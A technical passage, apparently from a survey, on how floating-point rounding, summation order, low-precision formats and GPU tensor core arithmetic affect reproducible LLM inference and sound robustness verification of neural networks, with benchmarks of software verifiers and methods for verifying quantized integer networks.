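Developers can make the deployed network always add in the same order, which avoids having to prove a property for every order. They can also make the order irrelevant, for instance by adding fixed-point numbers, since integer addition is associative unless it overflows. Most recent work keeps floating-point sums and fixes their order. It comes from people who run large language models and want the same request to give the same answer, for reproducible evaluations and for training.

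Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the same question 1,000 times, with the software set to choose the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at every step, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of summation on a GPU changes with the batch size. With few requests in a batch, the software splits each sum across several cores to keep them all busy, and with many requests it gives each core whole sums. A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Differences between runs are often blamed on GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but this is rarely the cause. A GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returned the same bits each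 time, and running a language model normally requires no operation whose order depends on timing. Batch size can also affect a small classifier, and Szász and colleagues had already seen accuracy change between batches of one and ten images.

Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with nothing else in the batch and still got different outputs. The differences disappeared when they turned off one library's implementation of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. Fixing the batch size therefore doesn't guarantee identical outputs unless someone has also checked that each operation repeats exactly.

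Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and it is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention is harder, because its sums grow with the length of the text and often have to be split. The lab's kernels fix the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a sum of 1,000 terms becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

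Later systems reduced the cost in different ways:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. Its competitor vLLM has a similar mode. *LLM-42* (2026) points out a drawback of such kernels: if one request in a batch needs a reproducible answer, the whole batch has to use them, which reduced throughput by 56% in one test.
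- *LLM-42* instead generates tokens with the usual fast kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order and discards any that differ.
- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape. Many fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, provided that the shape stays the same. BlockLock also fixes the shape, but only guarantees the result for the requests that need it.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the order changes because the software chooses between kernels according to the batch. Detent fixes the six to nine values through which the batch influences that choice.

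| Method | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, first version | 2.1 times (55 s instead of 26 s) |
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, improved attention | 1.6 times (42 s instead of 26 s) |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |
| BlockLock, compared with ordinary PyTorch batching | 1.005 to 1.008 times |

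The rows come from different models and hardware, so they do not rank the methods precisely, but they show that fixing the order no longer has to reduce performance much. None of the measurements used the small image classifiers on which researchers test verifiers. Such a classifier mostly multiplies matrices, so the 20% loss is probably the best estimate for it. A user who always runs it with the same batch size and the same repeatable kernels may lose no performance.

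### A fixed order may still be unknown

Batch invariance fixes the summation order only within one deployment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that outputs also change with the number of GPUs and the GPU version, and attributes the divergence to small rounding differences in early tokens that grow as generation continues. Xin and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to one model, one deployment and one set of fixed values.

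The second proposition helps only if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed network. That order may be undocumented, even if a batch-invariant kernel keeps it fixed. It also depends partly on the hardware, since different GPU matrix instructions can add their terms differently.

Even the source code may not reveal the order of summation. Xin and colleagues compared pairs of kernel settings that compute the same sums. In one case, 18 settings agreed with the reference bit for bit, but in another, two settings disagreed on 31 of 32 output values. Nothing in the code distinguished the two cases, so they had to measure the outputs.

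*Vosti* (2026) comes closest to what a verifier needs. It is a system for running language models, with machine-checked proofs that batch size, request scheduling and reuse of stored results never change the sequence of floating-point operations that produces an output. The proofs compare runs of the same kernel and do not bound the rounding error. A robustness verifier could try to read the sequence from the kernel's source code and follow it, but it would have to rely on the compiler being correct, as *Vosti* does.

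Until the order is both fixed and known, a sound verifier has to use a bound that covers every order the environment permits. Nobody has published one that is much tighter than γ_n and fast enough to compute for every unit of a large network. Such a bound has to use the sizes or signs of the individual terms, because γ_(n−1) is nearly the best possible for a bound that uses only n and the sum of the absolute values. For example, adding n − 1 ones to 2^53 one at a time in float64 leaves the sum at 2^53, and the resulting error of n − 1 almost equals the bound. Few units in a trained network add terms of such unequal size, so a bound based on the actual terms could be much smaller. It would also have to hold when each term is an interval, since the inputs vary over the region being verified.

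## Low precision, accelerators and inference software

In float32, the γ_n bound is loose but usually small enough that most certificates still hold. Large models usually run in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, where the same bound can exceed any realistic margin. The processors that handle these formats also depart from the standard error model in ways their makers do not document.

### Where the worst case stops being useful

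The one-layer example used for Lipschitz certificates had 784 inputs, an input norm of 10 and an absolute-weight norm of 5. Rounding in float32 could change its margin by at most 0.0023. In float16, γ₇₈₄ is about 0.47, so the bound is 0.47 × 5 × 10, or about 23, and the certifier has to subtract it twice from a margin of 0.5. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, n·u is 1.5 and γ is about 3.5, so the bound allows an error of up to 3.5 times the sum of the absolute products.

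Bfloat16 has the exponent range of float32 but only 8 significand bits, so its bound is weaker still. The two common 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, are named for their numbers of exponent and stored significand bits.

| Format | Unit roundoff | γ for 784 terms | Terms at which n·u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 2^-24 | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 2^-11 | 0.47 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 2^-8 | 20 | 256 |
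| E4M3 | 2^-4 | 4 × 10^20 | 16 |
| E5M2 | 2^-3 | 10^40 | 8 |

The last column also gives the value at which a running sum of ones stops growing. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 784 ones in sequence gives 256. Errors in these formats can therefore be large in practice as well as in theory, though far smaller than 20 times the sum of the terms.

Murray's certifier certified no inputs in float16 in any mode. It issues no certificates when n·u reaches 1 in any layer, as happens with the CIFAR-10 model. The modified GPUPoly also verified nothing in float16. Deeper networks make the problem worse because the correction to each layer's amplification factor is no longer negligible in float16. For a layer of 128 units with weights of random sign, the factor is about 37% larger than the spectral norm, and seven such layers enlarge an early error about nine times as much as they would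 in float32.

### Narrow products, wide sums

Murray's float16 network rounds to float16 after every operation, whereas accelerators usually multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32. A float16 significand has 11 bits, so the product of two float16 numbers needs at most 22 bits and fits exactly in float32's 24. *Rounding Error Analysis of Mixed Precision Block Householder QR Algorithms* (2019) uses this fact in its analysis of tensor cores, the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs. The additions round to float32, and rounding to float16 happens only when the finished sum is converted back.

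In the one-layer example, the additions can change the margin by 0.0023, and the conversion can change it by 2^-11 × 50, or 0.024. The next table compares the resulting limits with those for arithmetic that stays in one format.

| Arithmetic | Limit, 784 inputs | Limit, 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| float16 throughout | 23 | 174 |
| float16 products, float32 sum, float16 result | 0.027 | 0.034 |
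| bfloat16 throughout | 1,000 | 8 million |
| bfloat16 products, float32 sum, bfloat16 result | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a computed margin of 0.5 and L · ε = 0.4, the certificate holds in float16 if the software accumulates sums in a wider format, since 0.5 − 0.4 − 2 × 0.027 is positive. It fails in bfloat16 unless the software keeps the final scores in float32.

A tensor core adds several products at once. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) describes one step as

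z_i = z_(i−1) + x₁y₁ + … + x_b y_b

where the x and y values are in the low precision and the running total z is in the high one. The paper derives error bounds for whole matrix products from this step. Murray regards the error analysis of wide accumulation as established, citing Blanchard, Higham and colleagues' *Mixed Precision Block Fused Multiply-Add* (2020), and expects that modelling it would extend sound certification to the formats with the largest rounding errors. He has not yet done so.

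Only some sums need the wider format. In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025), Murray, El Arar, Filip and colleagues bound the error of each output component separately and use higher precision only for the numerically sensitive dot products. A dot product is sensitive if its terms nearly cancel, but not if they all have the same sign. Their analysis concerns one input at a time, whereas a certificate would need a choice of precision that is valid for every input in the region.

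Low precision also makes it easier to compute sums exactly. Every product of two E4M3 numbers is a multiple of 2^-18 and smaller than 2^18, so a 64-bit integer can hold the exact sum of 3,072 of them. *CertiSum* (2026), which concerns training in a 4-bit format, explains that exact accumulation gives the same result in any order because the correctly rounded sum is unique. The only error is then one final rounding, however many terms there are. A verifier could use this much smaller error bound if the deployed hardware or software accumulated exactly.

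### Why probabilistic bounds do not give proofs

The worst-case bound assumes that all n rounding errors have the maximum size and push in the same direction. Higham and Mary model them instead as independent random numbers with a mean of zero, and *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) credits them with the first rigorous result of this kind. Under that assumption, a standard inequality shows that the sum of n errors, none larger than u, exceeds

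λ · √n · u

with probability at most 2e^(−λ²/2). For λ = 6 the probability is about 3 × 10^-8. In float16, the limit for 784 terms falls from 0.47 to about 0.08, and for 3,072 terms from 3.5 to about 0.16. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2026) apply deterministic and probabilistic analysis to whole networks. Murray describes their result as a backward-error bound, which means that the computed output is the exact output of a slightly altered network.

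A robustness certificate has to hold for every input in a region, and the small probabilities of failure add up over those inputs. If each of 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be 2^784 inputs, and λ would have to be about 33 before the summed probabilities fell below 1. Because 33 is larger than √784 = 28, the probabilistic bound λ · √n · u would then be weaker than the worst-case bound n · u. Real pixels can take many more than two values, which would require an even larger λ. An argument that exploits the similarity of neighbouring inputs might do better than adding up the probabilities.

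A supplier who chooses the weights can also break the assumption that rounding errors are independent. When 784 ones are summed in bfloat16, for example, every addition after the 256th has the same error, a loss of exactly 1. Even without an adversary, the errors have a mean of zero only if the hardware rounds to nearest, and many accelerators do not.

### What the hardware computes

No public document specifies the exact arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores or AMD's matrix cores, so researchers have inferred it from tests. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that recovers undocumented summation orders. The test adds a huge number X, its negative −X and many copies of a small number. Any small number added to X or −X before the two cancel is lost to rounding, so the result shows how many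 were added afterwards. Repeating the test with X and −X in different positions reveals the whole tree of additions.

Knowing the summation tree can tighten the error bound considerably. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs by hand how one version of the NumPy library adds numbers on an Apple processor, and confirms the reconstruction bit for bit. NumPy splits each block of 128 terms among eight running totals of 16 terms each. No term goes through more than 15 additions within its running total, plus at most 7 to combine the totals, so the block's error bound can use γ₂₂ instead of γ₁₂₇.

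*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models every bit of the result, not just the order of operations. Its nine algorithms reproduce the matrix instructions of seven NVIDIA and two AMD GPUs. In tests of each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs, the model matched the hardware exactly, except for the unused bits that some instructions put into "not a number" results.

For 16-bit and 8-bit inputs, most NVIDIA tensor cores follow the same procedure:

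1. Multiply each pair of inputs exactly.
2. Align the products and the running total to the largest exponent among them.
3. Cut off everything beyond F binary places.
4. Add what remains, exactly.
5. Convert the sum to the output format, cutting off surplus digits if that format is float32.

The order of terms within one step does not affect the result, because the hardware discards digits before it adds. F is between 23 and 25 for 16-bit inputs, depending on the GPU. For 8-bit inputs, it is only 13 on the Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations, but NVIDIA raised it to 25 in the later Blackwell generation.

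Suppose an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, adds 32 products of E4M3 numbers, one equal to 1 and the other 31 equal to 2^-14. The exact sum is about 1.0019, but the H100 drops the small products and returns 1. A Blackwell GPU keeps them. The software may report float32 output on both GPUs.

The rules lead to an error limit. In a step with b products, each of the b + 1 terms loses less than 2^-F times the largest term, unless the inputs are subnormal, and the conversion loses a further relative error of up to 2^-t. (Here t is 23, or 13 for 8-bit inputs on Ada Lovelace and Hopper.) The error of one step is therefore at most

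((b + 1) · 2^-F + 2^-t) times the sum of the absolute values of its terms.

When an H100 adds 784 E4M3 products 32 at a time, the error bound has a factor of about 0.11. A verifier that assumed ordinary float32 addition would use γ₇₈₄ ≈ 4.7 × 10^-5, which is over 2,000 times too small. For float16 products on an A100, which adds eight at a time with F = 24, the factor is nearly 40% above γ₇₈₄. On an H100, which adds 16 of these products at a time with F = 25, γ₇₈₄ is large enough.

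AMD changed how its matrix units add numbers from one generation to the next. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), CDNA 1 rounds the exact sum once, CDNA 2 adds in pairs, and CDNA 3 aligns the terms much as NVIDIA's units do. Xie and colleagues found that CDNA 3 rounds down in one alignment step for 16-bit inputs, so its errors have a systematic bias, which a model that assumes mean-zero errors rules out.

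### An addition that can reverse the order of its results

GPUPoly's treatment of sums and the search for the extreme summation order both assume that increasing an operand never decreases a rounded sum. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* points out that this assumption can fail in hardware that adds several numbers at once without normalising in between.

Under the rules in *MMA-Sim* for the A100, increasing an operand can decrease the computed sum. Suppose the running total is 1 − 2^-24 and all eight products equal 2^-25. The largest exponent is that of ½, so the hardware keeps the products. The exact sum is 1 + 3 × 2^-24, which truncates to 1 + 2^-23 in float32. If the running total is 1 instead, the largest exponent is one higher, so the eight products fall just below the cut-off. The hardware discards them, and the result is 1.

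A verifier therefore can't run a bit-accurate model on the two ends of an interval and assume that every input in between gives a result between the two outputs. An error limit like the one above remains valid because it holds for each set of operands separately. Reasoning about the hardware's rules as logical constraints also remains valid. Valpey and colleagues (2025) wrote such constraints for the Volta, Turing and Ampere tensor cores for use in SMT solvers, and used them to show that a multiplication algorithm designed to be more accurate than an earlier one is less accurate on some inputs.

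They also dispute earlier reports that these units round towards zero when accumulating, whereas the later *MMA-Sim* model truncates. Such disagreements can arise with any model inferred from tests. Passing tests on a million random inputs makes an error unlikely in typical use, but those inputs cover a tiny fraction of the possible operands, and a manufacturer can change the arithmetic in its next product. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) handles such changes with a model that has an adjustable group size, number of extra alignment bits and rounding mode. It also reports that float64 tensor cores perform a plain sequence of standard operations, so the usual bound applies.

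### What an order-independent bound still covers

The γ_n bound assumes a sum of given products in which each rounding has a relative error of at most u. The table compares the common departures from textbook arithmetic with this assumption.

| Departure | Does the bound still hold? |
|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add, which rounds once for a product and an addition | Yes, because a skipped rounding is an error of zero |
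| A compiler regroups the terms of a sum | Yes, if the products stay the same |
| Subnormal numbers become zero | Yes, with a larger absolute error term |
| The accumulator cuts digits off | Only with a larger constant |
| A TF32 instruction receives float32 inputs | Only with an extra term for the changed inputs |
| Software merges two layers and rounds the new weights | Only for the merged network |
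| Winograd or Fourier convolution | No |
| Approximate exponentials | No, because they are not dot products |

TF32 is a 19-bit format that hardware stores in 32 bits. *MMA-Sim* found that the matrix units ignore the last 13 bits of each input. If software passes float32 weights to a TF32 matrix instruction, the relative error in each weight can reach almost 2^-10, about 16,000 times the unit roundoff of float32.

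Setting subnormal numbers to zero is harmless in float32 but can matter in float16, where nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than about 6.1 × 10^-5 are subnormal. A trained network may well have weights that small. AMD's CDNA 2 units replace subnormal inputs with zero. If 784 such weights were each multiplied by an activation of 1, replacing them with zero could change the sum by almost 0.05.

Winograd convolution fails in a more basic way. For a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ and inputs d₀, d₁ and d₂, one version computes the output d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ as

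(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

and reuses two of the products for the neighbouring output. Let the weights be 1, 0 and 0 and the inputs 1, 0 and 2^25. The output should be 1, and a direct float32 calculation gives 1. In the Winograd version, 1 − 2^25 rounds to −2^25, the other two products are 2^24 each, and the output is 0. The large input has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the γ_n bound, yet it destroys the result. A sound bound has to follow the rounding through the transformed inputs and weights.

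### Differences measured between platforms

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how often numerical differences between platforms reach a network's output. They ran the same convolutional classifiers and inputs on 75 hardware configurations, all with one version of TensorFlow. A single model and input produced up to 26 different vectors of class probabilities across these configurations, but the predicted class rarely changed on natural inputs.

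Each of the 64 CPU platforms always reproduced its own result. Differences between platforms came from the width of their vector instructions and the number of cores. Some differences disappeared on machines with more cores, where each core's share of the work was too small for the widest instructions.

On the 11 GPU platforms, 39 of 99 outputs changed from one run to the next. TensorFlow chose the convolution algorithm for each layer by timing every candidate once before the first inference, so a momentary delay could change the choice. On one P100 GPU, 33 runs used six sequences of algorithms and gave four different results. TensorFlow has an option that always takes the first available algorithm, but different GPUs support different algorithms.

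A set of CPU platforms gave nine distinct results for one of the models in float32, three after it was converted to float16, and four after it was converted to float64. The smaller number in float16 doesn't mean that float16 is more accurate, because coarser rounding can send slightly different values to the same number, and platforms can agree on a result that is far from the exact one. For the same reason, measured differences can't replace an error bound. They show how far apart two executions were on the inputs tried, but don't limit how far apart they could be on the worst input in a region.

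Rounding also accounts for a minority of the silent errors reported in language-model serving. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reports of such errors in the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and attributes about 19.4% to numerical precision, for example through accumulation in bfloat16. The rest came from faults in the serving framework, the model's code or the GPU kernels, and a bound on rounding would not catch them.

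### What transformers would need

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the same model can give different output scores for the same prompt on different inference systems. Language models are transformers, and Murray's theory does not yet cover residual connections, normalisation or attention, which make up much of a transformer. He notes that existing analyses of single executions already handle activation functions that introduce rounding error.

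A **residual connection** adds a block's output to its input, with a rounding error of at most u times the size of the sum. In bfloat16, the numbers around 100 are 0.5 apart, so adding an update of 0.2 to 100 changes nothing. A model with 64 blocks and two residual additions per block rounds 128 times in a row, and the error bound γ₁₂₈ in bfloat16 is about 0.65. Keeping the running values in float32 would reduce the bound to less than 10^-5.

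In **attention**, the model computes a score for each earlier token as a dot product, applies the exponential function and divides by the total to get weights that sum to 1. It then averages the tokens' value vectors with these weights. If rounding changes every score by at most δ, each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(2δ), and each component of the average changes by at most (e^(2δ) − 1) times the largest value. A score near 50 stored in bfloat16 can be off by 0.125, which can change a weight by 28%. With float32 scores, the effect is tiny.

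The bound also needs terms for the exponential, the division and the final average, and the first of these has to come from a guarantee about the library or hardware that computes the exponential. Many fast attention kernels process the tokens in blocks and rescale the partial sums whenever a larger score appears, so γ_n, which applies to a plain sum, doesn't cover their calculation. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) lists FlashAttention, a widely used kernel of this kind, among the techniques that gain speed by changing the order, precision or implementation of operations.

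The Lipschitz part of a certificate is also difficult because an attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The effect of a small change grows with the size of the input, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. A certifier would need a local constant for each input.

Layer normalisation could be the largest obstacle. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it magnifies any error from earlier layers when the standard deviation is small. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, often 10^-5, which limits the magnification to about 316. Three normalisations in a row could multiply an error by 3 × 10^7, enough to turn the unit roundoff of float32 into an error of almost 2. If a verifier can prove that the standard deviation stays above 1 throughout the region, only the normalisation's learned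 scale factors can magnify the error. A usable bound for transformers therefore requires tight bounds on the activations over the region, including the effects of rounding in all earlier layers.

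## Modelling the arithmetic exactly: program verification and integer networks

An error bound must cover every possible rounding error, which often makes it too loose to be useful for deep or low-precision networks. A verifier needs no such bound if it reproduces every rounding exactly. For a floating-point program, it can do this by translating the code into a logical formula about individual bits. Developers can also replace the network with one that computes in integers, whose sums need no rounding. Both methods give exact answers about a particular implementation, but so far only for small networks.

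### From an addition to a formula

A bit-precise solver treats a float32 number as 32 unknown bits and describes each operation by a circuit that computes it. Suppose, to keep the numbers short, that a format has four significant binary digits and the program adds 8 and 1.375, which are 1.000 × 2^3 and 1.011 × 2^0 in binary. The circuit works in four steps:

1. Shift the smaller number right by the difference between the exponents, here three places, which gives 0.001011 × 2^3.
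2. Add the significands to get 1.001011 × 2^3.
3. Shift the sum, if necessary, so that it starts with a single 1 before the point. Here it already does.
4. Keep four digits, 1.001, and use the dropped digits, 011, to decide whether to round up.

Let L be the last digit kept, G the first digit dropped, and S a bit that is 1 if any later dropped digit is 1. Rounding to nearest, with ties going to the even digit, means rounding up exactly when

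G ∧ (S ∨ L)

is true. Here G is 0, so the result is 9 instead of 9.375.

The formula has to describe these steps for every possible input. The shift distance depends on the input, so the formula includes shifts by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places, each switched on by one bit of the exponent difference. Each position in the addition produces a sum bit a ⊕ b ⊕ c and a carry (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ⊕ b)), where a and b are the digits, c is the incoming carry and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". The formula also needs cases for infinities, subnormal numbers and "not a number".

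One float32 addition takes roughly a thousand elementary logical operations, and multiplying by a known weight takes slightly more. A digit classifier with about 50,000 weights therefore becomes a formula with over 100 million operations.

The formula's size is proportional to the number of additions and multiplications, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially. Once a sum has been encoded as thousands of separate bits, the solver can no longer treat it as a sum. In the toy network, CROWN proved y ≥ −4 because the x₁ and x₂ terms cancelled in one line of algebra. A bit-level solver must derive such a cancellation from carries and shifts, and rounding may make it inexact.

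### Verifying the program

Software verifiers apply this kind of reasoning to whole programs. The user declares the inputs as arbitrary float32 values, restricts them with assumptions, and adds a check that calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier then tries to prove that no execution reaches the error function. Two related early works from 2021, QNNVerifier and *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, applied this approach to neural network code in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic.

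A proof about one execution depends on the number format and the order of operations, which C code specifies. It also depends on the compiler and its settings, because the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of floating-point operations to each implementation, and compilers may regroup sums if the user allows it.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that a real-number verifier can't detect. The SoftSign activation function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In float32, however, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15 + 3 × 2^-20. The decrease comes from rounding in the denominator. Float32 numbers just above 16 are 2^-19 apart, so 16 + 3 × 2^-20 lies halfway between two of them and rounds up to 16 + 4 × 2^-20. The denominator therefore grows by more than the numerator,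 and the quotient falls.

### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks in C, to find out how well existing software verifiers handle such code. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property to be verified holds in 450 tasks and fails in 462.

Each task comes with an expected answer. For functions of one variable, the researchers tried every float32 input. They built most of the networks so that the answer was known in advance. They also converted two sets of networks from VNN-COMP and ran the C code on the known counterexamples, dropping two tasks whose counterexamples no longer violated the property. For the 125 tasks in these sets where the property supposedly holds, they had to trust verifiers that reason about real numbers.

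They ran eight verifiers with the settings the tools' developers had chosen for an annual software verification competition. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
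| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a tool answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% wrongly. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, but PeSCo wrongly reported that the property held in ten tasks, nearly a third of its 34 "safe" verdicts.

ESBMC gave the most correct answers of the tools that made no mistakes. All the researchers help to develop ESBMC, although they say they ran it as they would an outside tool. Its results across versions are also less reassuring than the table. On the same tasks, the 2023 version gave 295 wrong verdicts, 210 of them false "safe" verdicts. A faulty implementation of one proof method had caused a surge in false "safe" verdicts, and nobody noticed until the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version, used in the table, gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but gave ten false "safe" verdicts,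 and the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114 tasks.

### Mathematical functions

Many false alarms came from calls to the standard mathematical library. The C code for a network that uses tanh calls a function whose source code is not in the file, and the standard doesn't specify its result to the last digit. CBMC typically assumes that such a function may return any number, sometimes within a plausible range. This assumption cannot make CBMC miss a violation, but it leads CBMC to report many that cannot occur.

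Manino and colleagues tried supplying the missing code from two open-source libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. MUSL uses established algorithms whose results are usually accurate to within a small error. CORE-MATH uses formally verified algorithms that round every result correctly, but it has no square root function. The table shows correct and wrong verdicts on all 912 tasks.

| Verifier | No library code | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
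|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |

The MUSL code removed most of the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka, but it added wrong verdicts for three other tools. It also gave the verifiers more code to analyse, which probably explains why ESBMC solved fewer tasks. A proof that uses MUSL's code covers only programs that run with MUSL, since another library may round tanh differently. A network that uses only ReLU avoids this problem, although CBMC also raised false alarms on ReLU networks.

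### How far bit-precise proofs reach

The verifiers did best on single layers with 2 to 10 units, where the average tool solved 42% of the tasks. For each category of complete networks, the average was below 10%. On the two sets from VNN-COMP, whose networks have 64 to 512 units, CBMC solved 80 of the 331 tasks and the other verifiers solved none.

Proving a property is harder than refuting it, because a single bad input can refute it. In one category of 108 tasks, on networks with layers of 4 to 24 units, ESBMC solved 16. Every verdict it reached for networks with layers wider than 4 units was a counterexample, and the 4-unit networks have fewer than 80 parameters. In another category, ESBMC did prove properties of networks with about 300 parameters. Murray's float32 certificates, which rely on a conservative error bound, cover networks with millions of parameters.

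Manino and colleagues plan to adapt branch-and-bound and linear relaxations to floating-point code. Such a verifier could reserve bit-precise reasoning for cases that an error bound leaves undecided. The formula for one ReLU case would still contain every addition and multiplication that its inputs can affect, so it is unclear how much larger a network this approach could verify.

### An integer neuron

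Changing the network's arithmetic makes the exact problem easier. In fixed-point arithmetic, a program stores each number as an integer multiple of a fixed unit. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.8 and −0.35, a bias of 0.1 and inputs 1.3 and 0.6, so that its exact output is 0.93. With a unit of 1/16 and 8-bit integers, the calculation is as follows:

1. **Scale.** Multiplying by 16 and rounding to the nearest integer turns the weights into 13 and −6 and the inputs into 21 and 10. Products of these integers are multiples of 1/256, so the bias uses that unit and becomes 26.
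2. **Multiply and add.** 13 × 21 − 6 × 10 + 26 = 239.
3. **Shift.** Moving the binary digits four places to the right divides by 16 and rounds down. The result is 14, again in units of 1/16.
4. **Saturate.** The program replaces negative results with 0, which does the work of the ReLU, and results above 127 with 127. Here 14 stays the same.

The output is 14/16 = 0.875. Almost all the error comes from the shift, which rounds 14.9375 down to 14.

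Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define a quantized network by the same operations: an exact integer sum, a shift that rounds down, and a limit on the result. Each unit rounds only once, however many inputs it has, whereas a float32 unit with 784 inputs rounds well over a thousand times.

### Why the order no longer matters

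The integer sum in the example is 239 whether the program starts with 273 − 60 or with −60 + 26. This holds for any number of terms if the register is wide enough. For n products of k-bit numbers, Henzinger and colleagues give the required width as

2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits.

With 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, this comes to 27 bits, and a 32-bit register can hold the sum of 32,768 terms. An overflow partway through doesn't change the result if the register wraps around and the final sum fits.

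Saturation must come after the sum is complete. With limits of −128 and 127, a program that saturates after every addition computes 100 + 100 − 100 as 127 − 100 = 27, but it gets 100 if it subtracts first. The specification must also define how the shift rounds, because some software rounds to the nearest integer and would return 15 instead of 14 in the example.

Once the specification fixes these rules, every correct implementation returns the same output, whatever the batch size or number of processor cores. In Szász and colleagues' deployed problem, this means the set r(x, E) has only one element, so a proof about one execution covers the whole environment. Float64 represents every integer up to 2^53 exactly, so a verifier can compute interval bounds on these sums without outward rounding.

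A proof about the original network does not carry over to the quantized one, which needs its own proof. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, describe a small network whose output never falls below 2.09375 in exact arithmetic. In an 8-bit version with a unit of 1/16, the output can fall to 2.0625, because the format can't represent the smallest permitted input, 2.09375, and rounds it down.

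### Bit-vector solvers and intervals

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) translates quantized networks into bit-vector formulas, which describe integer arithmetic bit by bit. These formulas are much simpler than those for floating-point code because they need no circuits for exponents, alignment or special values. They still grow quickly, and at first verification worked only for small networks.

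Henzinger and colleagues simplified the formulas with an interval analysis. Before calling the solver, their program computes an interval for each unit's input. It replaces the unit with the constant 0 if the interval lies entirely below zero, and with the saturation limit if the interval lies entirely above that limit. Otherwise, the interval may still rule out one of these two values. Saturation also stops the intervals from growing through the layers, because no output can exceed the limit.

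They tested the method on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, at four distances.

| Distance | Previous method, improved solver | With interval analysis and other simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% solved | 100% solved |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The full method solved 318 cases, but only 107 without the interval analysis and 88 without the simplified activation functions. Two other techniques, which reduced the number of bits per variable and reused multiplications, together added only a handful of cases.

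### Encoding the shift in a MILP

MILP solvers have no operation for shifting or rounding down. Mistry and colleagues found that two inequalities and an integer variable are enough. If v is the value before rounding, after a shift by F places, the rounded value z is an integer that satisfies

v − c ≤ z ≤ v, with 1 − 2^-F ≤ c < 1.

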